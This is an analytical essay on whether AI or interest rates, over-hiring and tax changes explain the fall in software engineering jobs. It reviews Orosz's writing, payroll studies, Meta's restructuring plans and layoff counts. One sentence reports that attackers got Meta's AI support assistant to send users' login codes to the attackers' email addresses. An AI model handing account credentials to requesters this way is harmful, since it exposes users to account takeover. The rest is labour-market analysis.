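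AI is only part of the reason job openings draw so many applications. After several years of layoffs, a good job would attract many qualified applicants even without it. A startup in Seattle received 800 applications for one position in three months, and its head of engineering said they were strong and came from people who had worked at companies like Microsoft and Amazon.

Chain of Thought's *Is AI taking software engineering jobs?* (2026), a summary of a podcast with the head of the recruitment-software company Greenhouse, reports that applications have risen 239% since ChatGPT's release, while "75% fewer" reach the hiring stage. It is unclear what the second figure measures. The much more plausible reading is that each application is 75% less likely to succeed. In that case total hires are down only about 15%, because there are 3.39 times as many applications and 3.39 × 0.25 is about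 0.85. If the number of hires had instead fallen by 75%, the job market would have nearly collapsed.

Trouble finding the right people can slow hiring, but it keeps listings up for longer, so it cannot explain why the number of listings fell after 2022. It could help explain why engineering openings have risen since 2024 while the number of engineers hired has fallen.

### Meta's plan to shrink its teams

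Meta is the strongest example in Orosz's writing of a company cutting jobs because of AI. In May 2026 it laid off 10% of its staff while reporting record revenue and profits. It also reassigned thousands of engineers to train its AI models by setting them programming tasks and checking their answers. In June, Orosz estimated that 4,000 to 5,000 of Meta's roughly 25,000 engineers were doing this work. He accused Meta's leaders of destroying a successful engineering organisation.

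In September, Orosz discussed a Reuters investigation into Meta's restructuring plans in *The Pulse*. In January, Meta's leaders had drawn up Project OT (Organization Transformation), which would have shrunk many teams by 60% through layoffs and transfers. An internal presentation showed teams of three to five people using AI to do the work of 10 to 20. Meta planned layoffs in May and November, and its personnel department expected them to exceed those of 2022 and 2023, when the company cut a quarter of its staff. Orosz suspects that Meta meant to lay off 30–40% of its whole staff. But the night before the May layoffs, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg called off planning for the November cuts.

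The documents are good evidence that Meta's leaders wanted to cut jobs because they expected AI to do much of the work. They do not show that AI could do it, because Meta dropped most of the plan before finding out. Finding out would require comparing what teams produced before and after the cuts.

Some teams lost 30–40% of their people, and Orosz says they struggled to keep up. At the end of May, attackers took over Instagram accounts by asking Meta's AI support assistant to send login codes to their own email addresses. People inside Meta told Orosz that AI had written and reviewed the faulty code, and that the team responsible had lost about half its staff. These problems do not prove that smaller teams with AI cannot work, because Meta had also moved experienced engineers away with little notice and badly damaged morale.

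Meta soon found it still needed many of the people it was losing. In August, Orosz reported that the company had reversed some planned layoffs in Britain. It was also trying to keep senior engineers who resigned by offering them between $400,000 and more than $1 million in shares, spread over three years.

Orosz has a "hunch" that Zuckerberg feared a smaller, faster company would overtake Meta, as Facebook had once overtaken Myspace. He agrees that AI is making startup teams smaller, but points out that those companies stayed small by hiring slowly, whereas Meta tried to shrink within a year. He also says a team needs at least six engineers to share emergency duty properly, more than Meta planned for its AI teams.

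### Has he changed his mind about the earlier slump?

In February 2025 Orosz doubted that companies were hiring less because they expected AI to make engineers more productive. By September 2026 he accepted that Meta had planned to cut thousands of jobs for that reason. His new judgement is about companies in 2026, and he has not used it to revise his explanation of the earlier years. The Pragmatic Engineer's page on its track record, which has entries up to April 2026, still lists his series on interest rates among his successful analyses.

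Meta's history also suggests that the two periods were different. According to Orosz, the company hired so many people in 2024 and 2025 that its workforce returned to its 2022 size. If its leaders already expected AI to replace engineers in those years, that expectation did not stop them from hiring.

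## Does other evidence bear him out?

Orosz bases his ranking of causes mainly on timing, international comparisons and conversations with people who hire. Economists have studied the same years using payroll records and household surveys. Their work gives little reason to think that AI started the slump, but some of it suggests that AI has since made it harder for beginners to find jobs.

### Fewer young workers in exposed jobs

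The best evidence for a larger role for AI comes from a Stanford study that first appeared in August 2025. The latest version, *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. The records cover 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month at the same set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. The authors sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work an LLM could affect, and software development is in the most exposed group.

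Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two most exposed groups of jobs and grew about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed jobs had therefore fallen 19% relative to the rest, compared with 15% a year earlier. Older workers showed no comparable gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew about 10% in the two most exposed groups.

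Companies reduced the number of young people in exposed jobs by hiring fewer of them, not by dismissing them. Young workers left those jobs less often than before. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used data on how people use Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Employment of young workers fell in occupations where people mostly give Claude whole tasks to do, but not in those where people mostly use it to help with their own work. It is hard to see why interest rates would produce that difference.

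### Could interest rates explain the gap?

They might, if young people in exposed jobs tend to work for companies that depend on cheap money. The study tested this by comparing different jobs inside the same company in the same month, a method called firm-time fixed effects. If a startup loses its funding and cuts every kind of job by half, the comparison shows no gap. A gap appears only if the company cuts some kinds of job more than others. Earlier versions of the study used this method to estimate a relative decline of 13%, and later 16%, for young workers in the most exposed jobs.

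The weakness of this method is that a company short of money may not cut evenly. It might stop building new products and let its junior developers go, but keep its warehouse staff. Higher interest rates would then open a gap between the two groups even if AI had no effect.

The authors therefore also adjusted for how strongly each occupation had reacted to interest rates in the past, and for other differences between occupations. The table shows how far employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind their employment in the least exposed fifth.

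| Adjusted for | Gap in growth, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 points |
| Remote work | 15.2 points |
| Share of workers with degrees | 9.1 points |
| All three | 8.0 points |

Interest rates make almost no difference here, but the measure of sensitivity to them comes from before 2020 and mainly reflects goods-producing industries such as construction, which scores high on it. It is a poor guide to venture-funded software companies, where Orosz thinks higher rates hurt most.

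Adjusting for education makes much more difference. It halves the gap, and the 8-point gap that remains after all three adjustments is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. If AI is good at what people learn at university, this adjustment removes part of AI's real effect. But if graduates have struggled for some other reason, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the larger figures overstate AI's effect.

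Other economists argue that the timing doesn't fit the AI explanation. In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) call that explanation flawed, and Fortune (2026) reports that Google economists blamed interest rates instead. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, cites two papers that found hiring in occupations exposed to AI began to fall after the Federal Reserve started raising rates in March 2022 but before ChatGPT came out.

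The Stanford authors have conceded part of this. In a February 2026 note, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, they wrote that the decline within firms became significant only in 2024, and that other factors probably caused at least some of the earlier losses. They are more cautious in their August 2026 version. The within-firm results still point the same way, but their precision depends on which firms are included, and they are sensitive to changes in how the authors process the data. The authors now lead with the simple 19% comparison, which is easier to reproduce but does not rule out other causes.

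They have a better answer to the idea that exposed jobs are merely falling back after a pandemic boom. Young people's employment in those jobs rose relative to other jobs in 2020, but by November 2022 was back to about its pre-pandemic relative level. It then kept falling for more than three years, even after interest rates had stabilised and begun to come down.

A general hiring freeze could also hurt beginners most, because they can't get in unless someone hires them. Torsten Slok, an economist at the investment firm Apollo, attributes their troubles to such a freeze, according to Fortune. A freeze alone should also have hurt young people in jobs less exposed to AI, but their numbers grew. It might still hit exposed jobs harder, because more of them require a degree, so more of their workers start at 22 or later. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap in jobs that don't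 require a degree.

ADP's clients may not be typical either. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the jobs most and least exposed to AI was about 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 points in a large Census Bureau survey, which is too small to rule out zero. But in professional, information and financial services, the two sources agree closely, at 23 and 21 points.

This evidence doesn't settle why young software developers lost jobs. The gap barely changes when the authors leave out all computer occupations, so over-hiring in tech and the Section 174 tax change cannot explain the general pattern, but that result excludes developers. In their February note, the authors attribute the young developers' job losses to "various factors".

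### Programmers of all ages

In *AI and Coder Employment* (2026), Federal Reserve Board economists Leland Crane and Paul Soto looked at programmers as a whole. They used the government's monthly household survey and counted as coders everyone in occupations where programming is an important skill, about 3.7% of American workers. The number of coders grew by about 4.9% a year before ChatGPT and by about 1% a year afterwards. In the industries that employ the most coders relative to their size, growth fell from 6% a year to roughly zero.

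Some of this could have happened because those industries were doing badly. Crane and Soto therefore estimated how fast coder employment would have grown if it had kept pace with other jobs in each industry. Suppose 60% of coders work in an industry where other jobs grow by 2%, and 40% in one where they grow by 5%. Coder employment should then grow by 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 5%, or 3.2%. If it grows by only 1%, growth in the industries cannot explain the 2.2-point shortfall. Crane and Soto found that, even with this adjustment, coder employment grew about three percentage points a year more slowly after ChatGPT than before.

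That is a large effect, but it is not necessarily due to AI. Crane and Soto's adjustment removes the effect of anything that shrinks all of an industry's jobs equally, but it cannot separate AI from other causes that hit coders harder than their colleagues. Two of the causes Orosz names could do that. Section 174 made developers more expensive from 2022 without changing the tax treatment of sales staff, and a company that hired too many engineers during the boom would later hire fewer engineers, not fewer accountants.

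In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (2026), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor find the Fed result reassuring. They stress that the number of software engineers is still growing, and add that some of the missing coders may have started their own businesses, which the study's method does not capture. They divide an engineer's work into deciding what to build, building it, and checking and taking responsibility for the result, and they think AI has shrunk only the building. They cite a study of 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub, in which AI agents increased the amount of code written eightfold but the number of software releases by only 30%.

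Narayanan and Kapoor, like Orosz, expect cheaper software to increase demand, and they think companies will probably need more engineers to meet it. TPRI (2026), a research group at Boston University, argues that earlier productivity gains in software had the same effect. Crane and Soto think this growth in hiring is more likely in the long run than the short run, because businesses need time to develop new products. If they are right, AI could reduce hiring for several years and then increase it.

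Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard studied about 25,000 workers in 7,000 Danish workplaces and found no measurable effect of AI on pay or hours. Denmark's labour market differs from America's, and the study dates from 2025, before AI could write most of a developer's code. Pay and hours can also stay the same for people who already have jobs while companies hire fewer beginners, so the Danish result does not contradict the Stanford one.

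### Block and AI-washing

Companies' own explanations for layoffs may be more direct evidence. Jack Dorsey defended Block's February 2026 layoffs by saying AI was "enabling a new way of working" with smaller and flatter teams. He pointed to improvements in AI models in late 2025.

Critics accused Block of AI-washing, or blaming AI for job cuts made for other reasons. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the company had more than tripled its workforce during the pandemic and was under great financial pressure. They quote Naoko Takeda, a data scientist at Block, who saw "very limited gains in productivity" from AI and quit despite being offered a 75% raise.

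Over-hiring explains why Block might have had more staff than it needed, but not why it cut so many of them in early 2026, after two earlier rounds of layoffs. Dorsey's account fits the timing better, since AI had just become much better at coding. Both explanations could be partly right, because an overstaffed company might put off painful layoffs until new technology gives it a reason or an excuse to make them.

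A breakdown of the jobs Block cut would help show whether AI or over-hiring was the cause. If it was AI, Block should have cut most heavily in work that AI does well, across the company. If it was over-hiring, the biggest cuts should have fallen on the teams that grew most during the pandemic. Narayanan and Kapoor apply a similar test to Snap, which also cited AI when it laid off about 1,000 people in April. They note that 150 of the jobs, in a variety of roles, were in its augmented-reality division, and that an activist investor had been demanding savings.

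It would also help to know whether Block's remaining teams kept up their output without rehiring, and whether they were already producing more with AI before the layoffs. Internal plans like Meta's could show what executives believed.

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI-washing is widespread. In one survey they cite, 59% of US hiring managers said they emphasise AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it is received better than financial problems. In another, of more than 1,000 executives, 21% had made large cuts in anticipation of AI, but only 2% had done so because of AI they were already using.

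The second survey is weaker evidence of AI-washing than they suggest. An executive who cuts jobs because he expects AI to do the work may be mistaken, but he isn't hiding his reason. People really did lose their jobs because of that expectation. Orosz describes a milder version of this in companies that "wait and see."

### Counting the job cuts blamed on AI

The most widely quoted tally of job cuts comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs. In its latest monthly report (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*), the firm counts 692,510 job cuts that US employers announced from January to November 2026, 41% fewer than in the same months of 2025. Technology companies announced 178,450 of them, up 16%.

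Employers blamed AI for 142,393 of this year's job cuts, or 21%, according to a summary of Challenger, Gray & Christmas' figures by the Chinese financial site CFi.CN (2026). That brings the total since 2023 to 214,218, which is consistent with the total of 71,825 by the end of last year in the firm's *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026).

The count rises and falls with a few big announcements. AI accounted for 20,992 cuts in November, more than 16 times as many as in October. CME Group, which runs financial exchanges, puts the May figure at 38,579. Those two months make up 42% of the year's total. The cuts are also not all software jobs. The employers citing AI in November included insurers and consumer-product makers, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026).

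CME Group explains that the figures for announced job cuts can include vacancies that a company has decided not to fill, and cuts that never happen. The figures are also a poor guide to the slump, which was mainly a fall in hiring, because companies need not announce that they are hiring less. The firm that compiles them began tracking AI as a reason for cuts only in 2023, after software listings had started to fall.

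The biggest problem is that employers choose which reason to give for layoffs. Since March 2025, New York State has asked companies that file notice of mass layoffs to tick a box if AI played a part. Narayanan and Kapoor found that by late May 2026 only one, Nespresso, had done so, for 46 of about 25,000 workers. Companies may exaggerate AI's role to impress investors and play it down on an official form to avoid attention, so neither source gives a reliable figure for AI's share of layoffs.

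### How a money-driven slump could also hurt beginners later

Orosz's explanation and the Stanford findings mostly concern different people at different times. Software job listings fell steeply from 2022, but the decline in employment that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found within firms became clear only in 2024 and affected workers aged 22 to 25. Orosz reports that recent graduates' share of engineering hires at larger tech companies dropped between 2023 and 2025, which is consistent with that later decline.

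A hypothetical company hires 30 engineers a year, nine of them beginners. When money gets tight, it cuts hiring to ten engineers, including three beginners. Two years later, it decides that AI can do some of the simpler work and hires only one beginner, for a total of eight engineers. AI then accounts for two of the 22 lost openings, so Orosz would be right to call it a smaller factor. But AI would also have removed two of the last three openings for beginners.

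The Fed result is also consistent with both explanations. Growth three points slower each year adds up to a shortfall of about 9% after three years. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the Stanford sample. If their share of coders is similar, a 19% shortfall among them would reduce total coder employment by less than 2%. Most of the slowdown must then have come from older coders, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign that older workers in exposed jobs were falling behind. AI might have affected experienced programmers more than experienced workers in other exposed jobs, but over-hiring and the tax change could also explain much of the rest.
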